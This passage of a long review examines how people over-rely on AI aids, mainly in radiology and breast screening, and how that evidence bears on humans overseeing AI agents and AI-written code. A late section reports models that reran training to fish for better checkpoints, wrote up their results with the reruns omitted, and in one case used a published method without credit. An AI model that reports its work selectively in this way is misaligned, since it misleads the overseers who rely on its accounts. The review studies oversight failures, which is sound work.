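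In one round, the radiologists heard that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file. In another, they heard that it would be deleted. In the last round, they heard that it would stay in the file, and a box marked the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Kept on file | Deleted | Kept on file, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed (AI label: normal) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
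| Healthy patients sent for a scan (AI label: abnormal) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

With boxes, radiologists missed significantly fewer of the cancers that the AI had labelled normal, and they also found more of the cancers it had labelled correctly. Few other display changes helped both when the aid was wrong and when it was right. The first result is odd, because images labelled normal had no box. The researchers suggest that boxes saved radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these. But the boxes always came last, when the radiologists were seeing the X-rays for the fourth time, so familiarity could also explain the improvement.

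The fall from 33.0% to 20.7% is a difference of only two or three readings out of 20, since five radiologists each read four such cancers. Radiologists working alone had missed almost none of these cancers, so most of the harm remained even with the box. The mammography programs in earlier experiments also marked suspicious areas, and readers who used them still missed unmarked tumours.

Deleting the results significantly reduced unnecessary scans, by about two readings out of 40, but the fall in missed cancers could be due to chance. If a radiologist overrules an AI system on the record and turns out to be wrong, that record could be evidence in a lawsuit, so agreeing is safer even when they suspect the AI is mistaken. If that is why they agreed, teaching them about the AI's limits would not help, because they already doubted it. These radiologists knew they were in a study and risked nothing,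 so the effect may be larger at work.

### How the displays compare

Only the Milan heatmaps, the boxes on chest X-rays and the deletion of AI results produced a statistically significant fall in errors when the AI was wrong without apparently worsening performance when it was right. Six radiologists tested the heatmaps and five tested the other two changes, and both the heatmaps and the boxes were tested last in their experiments. The larger, randomised experiments found either no clear protection or a general shift towards following the AI. That shift helps when the AI is more accurate than its users, but it makes them less likely to catch its mistakes.

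| Change to the display | Setting | When the aid is wrong | When the aid is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps added to ratings | 457 hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Accuracy fell 9.1 points instead of 11.3; could be chance | Accuracy rose 4.4 points instead of 2.9 |
| Heatmaps added to ratings | Six breast radiologists, mammograms | Followed 17.8% of wrong ratings instead of 36.1% | 90.1% accurate, against 86.2% without AI; effect of heatmaps alone unclear |
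| Boxes instead of similar images | 220 physicians, chest X-rays | 23.6% accurate instead of 26.1% | 92.8% accurate instead of 85.3% |
| Written reasoning | 95 tutors and online workers, judging praise | More overreliance | Less underreliance |
| Separate verdicts and explanations | 240 adults, used-car prices | Overrode 35% of wrong advice instead of 44% | Followed 77% of right advice instead of 68% |
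| Explanations, with evidence one click away | 208 online workers, fact-checking | No significant change | No significant change |
| AI that sometimes declines to advise | 455 adults, personal finance | Not tested | Confident users accepted more advice; others perhaps less |
| Own answer before the AI's | Six breast radiologists, mammograms | Misled in 33.9% of cases instead of 36.1% | Unclear |
| CAD on request | Nine readers, mammograms | Not separated; sensitivity rose from 25.1% to 34.8% over all cancers | Not separated |
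| Box around the suspicious area | Five radiologists, chest X-rays | Missed 20.7% of cancers instead of 33.0% | Found more cancers |
| AI result deleted, not kept on file | Five radiologists, chest X-rays | Unnecessary scans for 80.5% of patients instead of 86.0% | More accurate than without AI in either case |

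## Which changes to the workflow improve the joint result?

A hospital can change who looks at a case, when they see an AI program's output, and who makes the final decision, all without changing the program's display. The simplest such change is to have people judge each case before they see the output, so that it can't influence what they look for.

### Reading first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI program that was right 94% of the time. Eleven saw the program's output together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could then revise them. The clearest results come from findings on which experts seldom disagree:

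| Radiologists' accuracy | AI shown at once | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who read the image before seeing the AI's output agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were no better at telling good advice from bad, since d′ was about 2 in both groups. On these figures, showing the AI's output immediately produces more correct answers as long as the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. However, with so few radiologists, the differences in the table could be due to chance.

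Those who read first changed their answer in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, so the AI had little chance to correct their mistakes. They also found the AI less useful. Both groups spent a little over three minutes on an average image, so the usual objection that reading first takes longer did not hold here.

Doctors scored about the same overall whether they consulted a chatbot before or after answering on their own. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 70 physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who consulted it first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% before they saw its advice. The three-point gap could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who consulted GPT-4 first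 scored 8.9 points higher. Because GPT-4 was usually right, the trial provides little evidence about whether either order protects doctors from wrong advice.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI can be less independent when physicians answer first. These physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case before considering those answers, but its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen a physician's answers. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion from a chatbot is therefore better off giving it only the case.

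In some radiology studies, the AI is designed to depend on the reader's input. In one described by AuntMinnieEurope, residents and neuroradiologists wrote down what they saw on brain scans and their three most likely diagnoses. GPT-4.1 then made suggestions based on their descriptions. A model that receives only the description cannot detect a tumour the reader overlooked.

Several recent studies of language-model advice had trainees record their own view first, but this does not show that the step protects them from overreliance. In *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance*, trainees' accuracy on brain tumours rose from 48.0% to 58.8% after they saw the model's suggestions. They were evidently still open to advice, but no comparison group saw the suggestions before recording a view.

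A persuasive argument can also change a person's first opinion. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers judged chest images with advice from language models. In one case, four of five readers accepted a wrong diagnosis that came with a convincing rationale. Across the study, better rationales made readers more likely to accept wrong suggestions, while readers with more expertise were less likely to accept them.

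In the Milan mammography study, too, wrong AI ratings misled radiologists about as often when they had decided first as when they hadn't. Its researchers still recommend that radiologists first read the images without AI and keep a written record of that reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope. Even if the reading order doesn't change decisions, the record shows which mistakes a reader made alone and which they made only after seeing the AI's output. A hospital can't otherwise tell these apart in daily work.

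### One reader instead of two

Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram, so software can also replace one of them. Fiona Gilbert's team tested this in Britain with computer-aided detection (CAD). AuntMinnie (2008) reports that 28,723 women had their mammograms read both ways, by two people and by one person with CAD. Two readers found 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women, and one reader with CAD found 7.02. The recall rate was half a percentage point higher with CAD. For every 10,000 women, a programme using CAD would need 10,000 fewer readings and recall about 50 more women.

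Each method found about 200 cancers and together they found 227, so each must have found about 25 to 30 that the other missed.

The trial shows that one reader with CAD can match two readers, but it does not show that CAD improved anyone's judgement, because it did not test a single reader without CAD. Gilbert's team noted that a second reader usually raises detection by 4% to 14%. On that basis, one reader without CAD would have found 6.2 to 6.8 cancers per 1,000, and CAD would have added 0.2 to 0.8. Gilbert told AuntMinnie that programmes using CAD should have someone arbitrate doubtful recalls to keep the number of recalls down.

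### Sorting cases by risk

A newer approach uses AI to determine how many people look at each image. The Swedish MASAI trial, which found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, worked this way. In the procedure Conti and colleagues describe, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Readers looked at the images first without the program's marks and then with them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

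*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, including interval cancers, which surface between screenings. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

In PRAIM, a study of routine screening, German radiologists also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports the figures. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so the women screened with AI may have differed from those screened without it.

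| | Gilbert's trial | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | One reader with CAD against two readers | AI sorting and marks against two readers | Screening with AI against screening without it |
| Women | 28,723, read both ways | 105,934, randomised | 463,094, not randomised |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.02 against 7.06 | 6.4 against 5.0 | 6.7 against 5.7 |
| Women recalled | 0.5 points more with CAD | 2.2% against 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 3.7% against 3.8% |
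| Interval cancers per 1,000 | Same women under both methods | 1.55 against 1.76 | — |
| Readings | Half as many | 44% fewer | — |

Nearly all of the reduction in workload in MASAI came from dropping the second reader for most examinations. About 90% of examinations had one reader and 10% had two, an average of 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer. The radiologists could therefore look at every image without AI first and still do much less work.

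Sorting alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers detected, because every woman in the comparison group already had two readers. If radiologists had judged each image as they would have without AI, removing the second reader from nine in ten examinations could hardly have raised detection. The program's marks and scores, or the lighter workload, must have changed their decisions. Specificity stayed the same, so they did not find more cancers merely by recalling everyone whose images looked slightly suspicious.

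The sorting may itself have made radiologists more alert. In Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Suppose 10,000 women attend, screening can find cancer in 64 of them, and a tenth of the women get the top score. This high-risk group would have about 56 cancers in 1,000 examinations, or one in 18, while the rest would have eight in 9,000, or about one in 1,100. Radiologists who know that an image is from the high-risk group therefore have good reason to look harder.

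Radiologists have an equally good reason to relax with the other pile, which only one of them reads. In the same Norwegian data, the program gave its top score to only 45% of interval cancers, so most of those women would have had one reader. Some of these tumours were probably not visible yet. But if the program misses a visible tumour, the woman loses her second reader, and the remaining one sees a reassuring score. MASAI shows that the whole system did well despite this risk. Radiologists may not have become better at catching the program's mistakes, because following every mark of a good program would also have led them to find more cancers.

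It is also unclear how many of the additional detections helped patients. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, when they may or may not have been harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that none of MASAI's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

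Other screening programmes may not get the same results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, notes that only one randomised trial, in one country with one AI program, has shown higher detection. It also pooled studies of how well AI programs perform alone. These studies measured the chance that a program gives a woman with cancer a higher score than a healthy woman. The average was 89%, but the likely range for a new screening programme was 73% to 96%.

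### Giving some cases wholly to one side

In MASAI, a person still read every image. An experiment with chest X-rays, by Nikhil Agarwal, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues, suggests that this may not always be the best use of people. Rajpurkar described it in a keynote reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the 227 radiologists on one measure and more accurate than 90% on another. Yet seeing its predictions did not, on average, make the radiologists more accurate.

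The researchers thought radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, while its uncertain predictions made radiologists perform worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that the AI handle the cases where it is confident and that doctors handle the rest, using AI help only when the doctors are unsure.

An invented example shows why this could beat giving doctors advice on everything. Of 1,000 cases, the AI is confident about 700.

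| Accuracy | AI confident (700 cases) | AI unsure (300 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 88% | 80% | 85.6% |
| AI alone | 96% | 65% | 86.7% |
| Doctor sees AI's advice on every case | 91% | 76% | 86.5% |
| AI decides when confident, doctor decides the rest | 96% | 80% | 91.2% |

Doctors who receive the AI's advice lose some of its advantage on the 700 cases and adopt some of its mistakes on the 300. Dividing the cases between them and the AI avoids both problems and leaves doctors with less than a third of the work. However, nobody then reviews the 28 errors the AI makes while confident. This may be unacceptable if some of those errors are fatal, or if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy poorly at a particular hospital.

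Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that people with AI generally did better than people alone but, on average, worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, where GPT-5.1 was more accurate than its users, overriding its advice was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

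Hospitals that divide cases also have to decide what to show the people who get the difficult ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could be due to chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. The study found no such imbalance when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. If a hospital refers a case to a doctor because the AI is unsure, showing the AI's guess may bias the doctor's opinion.

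Open-ended diagnosis is harder to divide between physician and AI than image reading is. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues used the same cases, but their physicians gained about seven to ten points from AI. The structured comparison of the physician's and the AI's opinions may explain the larger gain. But Everett's physicians were also more used to AI, since only 8% had never tried it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

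### Keeping the two opinions apart

Another possibility is to never show people the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, another person who has seen neither answer decides.

With p for a person's accuracy and a for the AI's, and assuming that all three err independently, the accuracy of this arrangement is

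p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The terms cover cases where both the first person and the AI are right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. If the people are each right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the result is about 83%. In the earlier example with the same accuracies, a person taking the AI's advice reached 79%, and doubling their ability to tell good advice from bad raised this to 82%. Changing the workflow therefore gives a slightly better result than doubling that ability, which few courses have come close to doing.

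Berger and colleagues recombined recorded decisions from their ten datasets to test having another person break ties when the first person and the AI disagreed. In every dataset, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, with an overall gain of 4.45 percentage points. The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, whereas people who received its advice switched to it only 34% of the time.

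Keeping the opinions apart did 10.4 points better than giving advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. A study that looked only at the AI's errors would make this workflow look more dangerous than giving advice, even though nobody in it could overrely on advice. On these figures, keeping the opinions apart is the better choice if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time, and the AI was right 77% of the time in the ten datasets.

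The comparison is somewhat unfair because the separate-opinion arrangement used more human labour. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, while the people who received advice had no colleague to help. The result also depends on how accurate the tie-breaker is. When the first person was among the least accurate third, accuracy was 17 points higher than with AI advice if the tie-breaker came from the top third, but about a point lower if the tie-breaker came from the bottom third. No one in these studies has yet worked under this arrangement. Real tie-breakers would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, which might make them more careful.

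In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a threshold, the case went to a group discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this did better than conventional reading. It doesn't reduce the number of readings, but radiologists who don't see the AI's marks can't be reassured by the absence of one.

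### Checking that people still catch errors

Where people do see the AI's output, a hospital needs to know whether they still notice its mistakes. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that managers should track how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If a radiologist accepts 99 results out of 100 from a program that is right 95% of the time, the manager should talk to that radiologist.

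Tracking how often people agree with a program would pick out those who accept almost everything, but a normal agreement rate does not prove good judgement. Suppose a program is right on 95% of yes-or-no decisions, and a radiologist overrules it on 5% of them, chosen at random. The agreement rate looks ideal because it matches the program's accuracy, but the radiologist is right only 90.5% of the time, compared with 95% if they had accepted everything. Managers who push people towards a target rate could therefore make results worse. *Augmentation or erosion* suggests monitoring disagreement rates together with tests of unaided skill, but presents this as a proposal that still needs validation.

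Planted test cases would measure more directly whether readers catch cancers that the software misses. As Alberdi and colleagues suggested for CAD, a screening programme could occasionally include an old mammogram with a known cancer and remove the software's mark. A reader who sees 10,000 mammograms a year would see only about eight cancers that good software had missed, and might not learn about them for a year or two. Fifty planted cases would add half a percent to the workload and could provide feedback the same day.

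Nobody appears to have tested this in AI-assisted screening. Fifty cases would give only a rough score for each reader, since someone who catches 35 could have a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 83%. The cases would also make missed cancers seem several times more common than they are, so readers might recall more healthy women. A trial would need to count those recalls as well as the planted cancers that readers catch, and the software would have to block letters to the fictitious patients.

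Besides testing readers with planted cases, hospitals need to test the program, especially after an update. In the Norwegian comparison, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, so the share of these cancers that would get only one reader fell by half. But the newer version was no better with interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). A reader told only that the update was more accurate might look less carefully for these.

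Individual clinicians can't easily tell how often a program is wrong. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that in an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, the program missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw one alert at a time and had no way to work out these rates. A local audit can measure them and provide the facts needed to teach clinicians about the program's limits.

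### Practice without the aid

People can catch an aid's mistakes only if they can still do the job without it. The main evidence that they may lose this ability comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

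A fall of six points is large (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But *Augmentation or erosion* lists several objections. The study wasn't randomised and covered short periods, so a trend, the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall. Once a clinic has AI, doctors may also choose to work without it on patients who are unlikely to have adenomas. Even if the doctors became worse, the study can't show whether they had lost skill or were trying less hard, or how long the effect lasted.

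Even with a loss of this size, AI could still benefit patients overall. In two randomised trials, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about nine and 14 percentage points. If that share rises by nine points when AI is on and falls by six when it is off, patients as a group gain as long as doctors use AI in more than 40% of examinations. However, this calculation counts all adenomas equally, and in the trial with the 14-point gain, the benefit came mostly from small ones. It also leaves out that doctors' unaided skill helps them catch what the AI misses when it is on.

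Regular sessions without AI would keep people in practice and show whether their skill was declining, but we don't know how many sessions they would need. Reading each case before seeing the AI's output gives some of the same practice with little extra work. That practice may be a better reason to read first than the weak effect on overreliance, provided that people take the first reading seriously when they know the AI's answer will follow.

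### The legal risk of disagreeing

A doctor may believe that an AI is wrong and still follow it for fear of a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes research in which Michael Bernstein's team presented mock jurors with malpractice cases. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a case where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and 78.7% did in a case about a missed lung cancer. Both percentages were lower when the AI had missed the problem too.

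These attitudes encourage both kinds of overreliance. Overruling a flag is risky, so a cautious doctor orders another scan even when the flag looks false. Missing a disease is less risky for the doctor if the AI missed it too, so the doctor has less to fear from trusting the AI when it flags nothing.

Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's legal risk, if the doctor has time. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, but they might also protect clinicians who follow one carelessly.

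The same worry affects what hospitals keep on file. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment ordered fewer unnecessary scans when they knew that the AI's result would be deleted. Mark Watts, an imaging specialist who once decided that a group of 19 hospitals should not store CAD marks, cites the experiment to support deleting AI suggestions. But a hospital that deletes the AI's output cannot audit how its doctors respond to errors, and doctors who disagreed with the AI for good reasons lose the evidence of what they saw. *Augmentation or erosion* supports having clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation instead. A hospital could keep such records outside the patient's file and use them only for audits, but this would reassure doctors only if they believed that a court could not demand the records.

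## What does this evidence imply for people who oversee advanced AI?

Many people outside medicine and aviation now check the work of AI systems. Programmers approve code that AI wrote, researchers judge whether a model's scientific result is real, and office workers approve the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as running commands or sending emails. Some of the earlier findings should hold for them too. They will probably overlook more problems when a checking tool flags nothing, and a general warning may make them doubt good output along with bad. Specific teaching is less certain to help them as much as it helped the Berlin students, because these jobs differ from the experiments in several ways.

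### AI help for people who check AI

The most direct recent evidence comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which studied people checking AI output with and without help from another AI. It collected judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions like those overseers face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. The most common answer among three people counted as the human verdict. In one condition, people worked alone. In another, they saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. In the third, Gemini split the question into parts and suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high.

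| Human accuracy | Alone | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Question in parts with Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | — |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | — | 21.8% |
| Unsafe agent plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

As in the British CAD trial, the average hid changes in opposite directions. With help, people were more accurate where the model was right and much less accurate where it was wrong. They also became better at recognising safe plans but worse at recognising unsafe ones, missing 18.8% with candidate answers on the screen, up from 10.3%.

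If an AI system judges every case and people are there to catch its errors, the second and third rows of the table matter more than the first. When people worked alone, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. When they saw Sonnet's candidates, that share fell to about 7%.

Offering alternatives did little to help people avoid Sonnet's errors. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another listed candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about values. They did worse than if they had picked at random, even though the display did not show which candidate Sonnet preferred.

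Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons between conditions are observational, so some of the differences may come from who did the rating. They also chose tasks on which models did fairly badly, and on some factual questions the helper had no web search but the comparison model did. These limitations don't explain the drop on unsafe plans as easily, but that result needs a randomised test.

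A Google DeepMind study separated its groups more cleanly. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already judged all 1,918 sentences, and the main comparison covers the 280 for which its confidence was lowest. Nine groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's work, and a tenth saw none of it.

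Every display of the AI's material warned people in several places that it could be misleading and that any verdict might be wrong. People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning still did significantly worse than the unaided group on sentences the AI had misjudged. No group got help without the warnings, so they may have prevented some errors that the study could not detect, but they did not stop overreliance.

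Only one display helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. It showed the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict.

| Human accuracy | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to people. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also had search results and quotations. On these figures, about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors were in sentences that no person checked because the AI was confident in its wrong answer. Better teaching could not have helped the human checkers catch any of those errors.

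Participants also improved with practice. Unaided accuracy over all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. In that round, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing people the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone. Weaker participants may have dropped out by then, but the result fits the medical studies in which knowing the disease seemed to protect people better than knowing about AI.

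### When the overseer could not do the task alone

Teaching people about an AI system's limits can keep them from abandoning a right answer when the system is wrong, but it can't help them with questions they would have gotten wrong on their own. In Shi and colleagues' study, people working alone were right on only 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. A course that removed all overreliance would only bring assisted people back up to 37% on those questions.

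*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found even less room for people to improve on the AI. Its participants were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining their judgements with the AI's raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

As models take on longer tasks, fewer overseers have time to redo the work. The evaluation group METR measures task length by how long a task takes skilled humans, and finds the length at which a model has a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks and reaches up to 27 hours for public models.

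People can still judge much of what they couldn't quickly produce. For example, a programmer can run tests on code that would have taken a week to write. People may also still be better judges of ordinary office work than AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

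Overseers who can't solve the task themselves would therefore benefit from learning when to ask for a test, a source or a specialist. If they learn only to doubt the AI, they still have to choose between accepting work they can't assess and rejecting work that is probably right.

### Two harmful actions in a thousand

In most experiments on wrong advice, errors are far more common than they would be for someone overseeing a good system. An invented example shows why this matters. An agent takes 1,000 actions, two of them harmful, and a reviewer checks them all. Before a course on the agent's limits, the reviewer catches half of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. After the course, the reviewer catches 60% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

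| Per 1,000 actions | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught (of 2) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| False alarms | about 50 | about 100 |
| Flags that are correct | 1 in 51 | 1 in 84 |

It would be accurate to report that the course raised detection from 50% to 60%, but the reviewer has only become more suspicious. The reviewer is no better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, because d′, which measures that ability, falls slightly, from about 1.6 to 1.5.

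Operators' added suspicion may still be worthwhile. Each additional harmful action they catch comes with about 250 additional false alarms, which is about 42 hours of work if each takes ten minutes to clear. That much work is justified to stop an action that would have deleted a hospital's records, but not one that would have sent a badly worded email.

But the company may not have time to investigate every flag. Suppose it can investigate 60 per 1,000 actions. Before the course, the reviewer raises 51 flags, so the company can investigate them all and find the one harmful action among them. After the course, the reviewer raises 101. If the company picks 60 of those at random, it finds about 0.7 harmful actions on average. The company therefore catches fewer harmful actions after the course, even though the reviewer flags more of them.

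The company also could not easily discover this from daily work. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 50% one, it would need nearly 400 harmful actions in each of two groups of reviewers, which means each group would have to review almost 200,000 actions in total. The company would also have to know about the harmful actions that everyone missed. Planted cases avoid both problems if they resemble real failures.

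Cancer is rare in screening too, so screening is a fair model for this part of an overseer's work. But a missed tumour usually grows until somebody finds it, and the screening programme can then review the old images, whereas a harmful action by an agent, such as a small data leak, may never be discovered.

### More code than reviewers can read

In most of the medical experiments, people could take as long as they needed with each case, but reviewers of AI-written code often can't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of code changes carried the company's label for AI-written work. The number of changes had tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each had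 about twice as many changes to review. The typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of code changes with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of close attention to give, and to have approved the additional changes with less. This is only an indication, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

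The company saw no visible collapse in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they followed AI-written changes with bug fixes no more often than with new features. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. However, the researchers warn that these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, which can take much longer to appear.

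A course on AI limitations doesn't give reviewers more time. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a month, a careful review takes 30 minutes, and careful reviews catch 60% of serious faults. With 20 changes a month, the reviewer catches 60% of the faults. With 40 changes, half get no careful review, and the reviewer catches only 30%. If a course raises the catch rate of a careful review to 70%, the reviewer catches 35%. But if the checks it teaches also lengthen each review to 40 minutes, the reviewer gets through only 15 of the 40 changes and catches 26% of the faults, less than the 30% caught before the course.

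These invented figures are based on the assumptions that a quick look catches nothing and that the reviewer can't tell which changes are risky. A course that taught people which changes to review carefully would do better, but it would require knowing which kinds of change the AI gets wrong, and those may be different next month.

### When the AI writes the account of its own work

Readers using CAD could see the whole image that it marked, but people who oversee AI research often start from a report that the AI wrote about itself.

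Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Both models' write-ups implied success, but Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the better attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed.

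When their methods failed, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up omitted them.

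Reporting only the best of several runs can greatly inflate a result. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will be, on average, about 1.5 points above the method's true level. A reviewer can correct for this if they know there were ten runs, but not if they read only the final report.

Owen and Bye found that the write-ups weren't directly untrue but left out important information. People are bad at noticing omissions, whether a missing prompt on a mammogram or a missing sentence about nine other training runs. Teaching reviewers that models overstate their results is accurate, but on its own it only gives them reason to discount every report, including the honest ones. The lesson becomes useful when reviewers also get the transcripts and the full list of runs. Owen and Bye used the same evidence to find that a later model,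 GPT-6 Astra, had based its entry on the published method without crediting it. They could tell partly because the model had searched the starting code for the method's name.

Another reason to expect worse results than in the clinic is that developers train language models on human judgements of their answers, whereas nobody trained CAD to win radiologists' approval. Shi and colleagues point out that this training can reward answers that look good but aren't. The mistakes that survive it will tend to be the ones that human judges miss. Ibrahim and colleagues add that a language model's answer can be partly right, and that its fabrications are as fluent and confident as its facts, so users can't tell them apart by tone.

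On the other hand, overseers of software have an advantage over radiologists because they can rerun an experiment, test a program or undo a change.

They can also ask another AI to look for faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Shi and colleagues likewise found that Sonnet and Gemini shared more errors with each other than either shared with people. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than an independent reviewer would.

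### Limits that change within weeks

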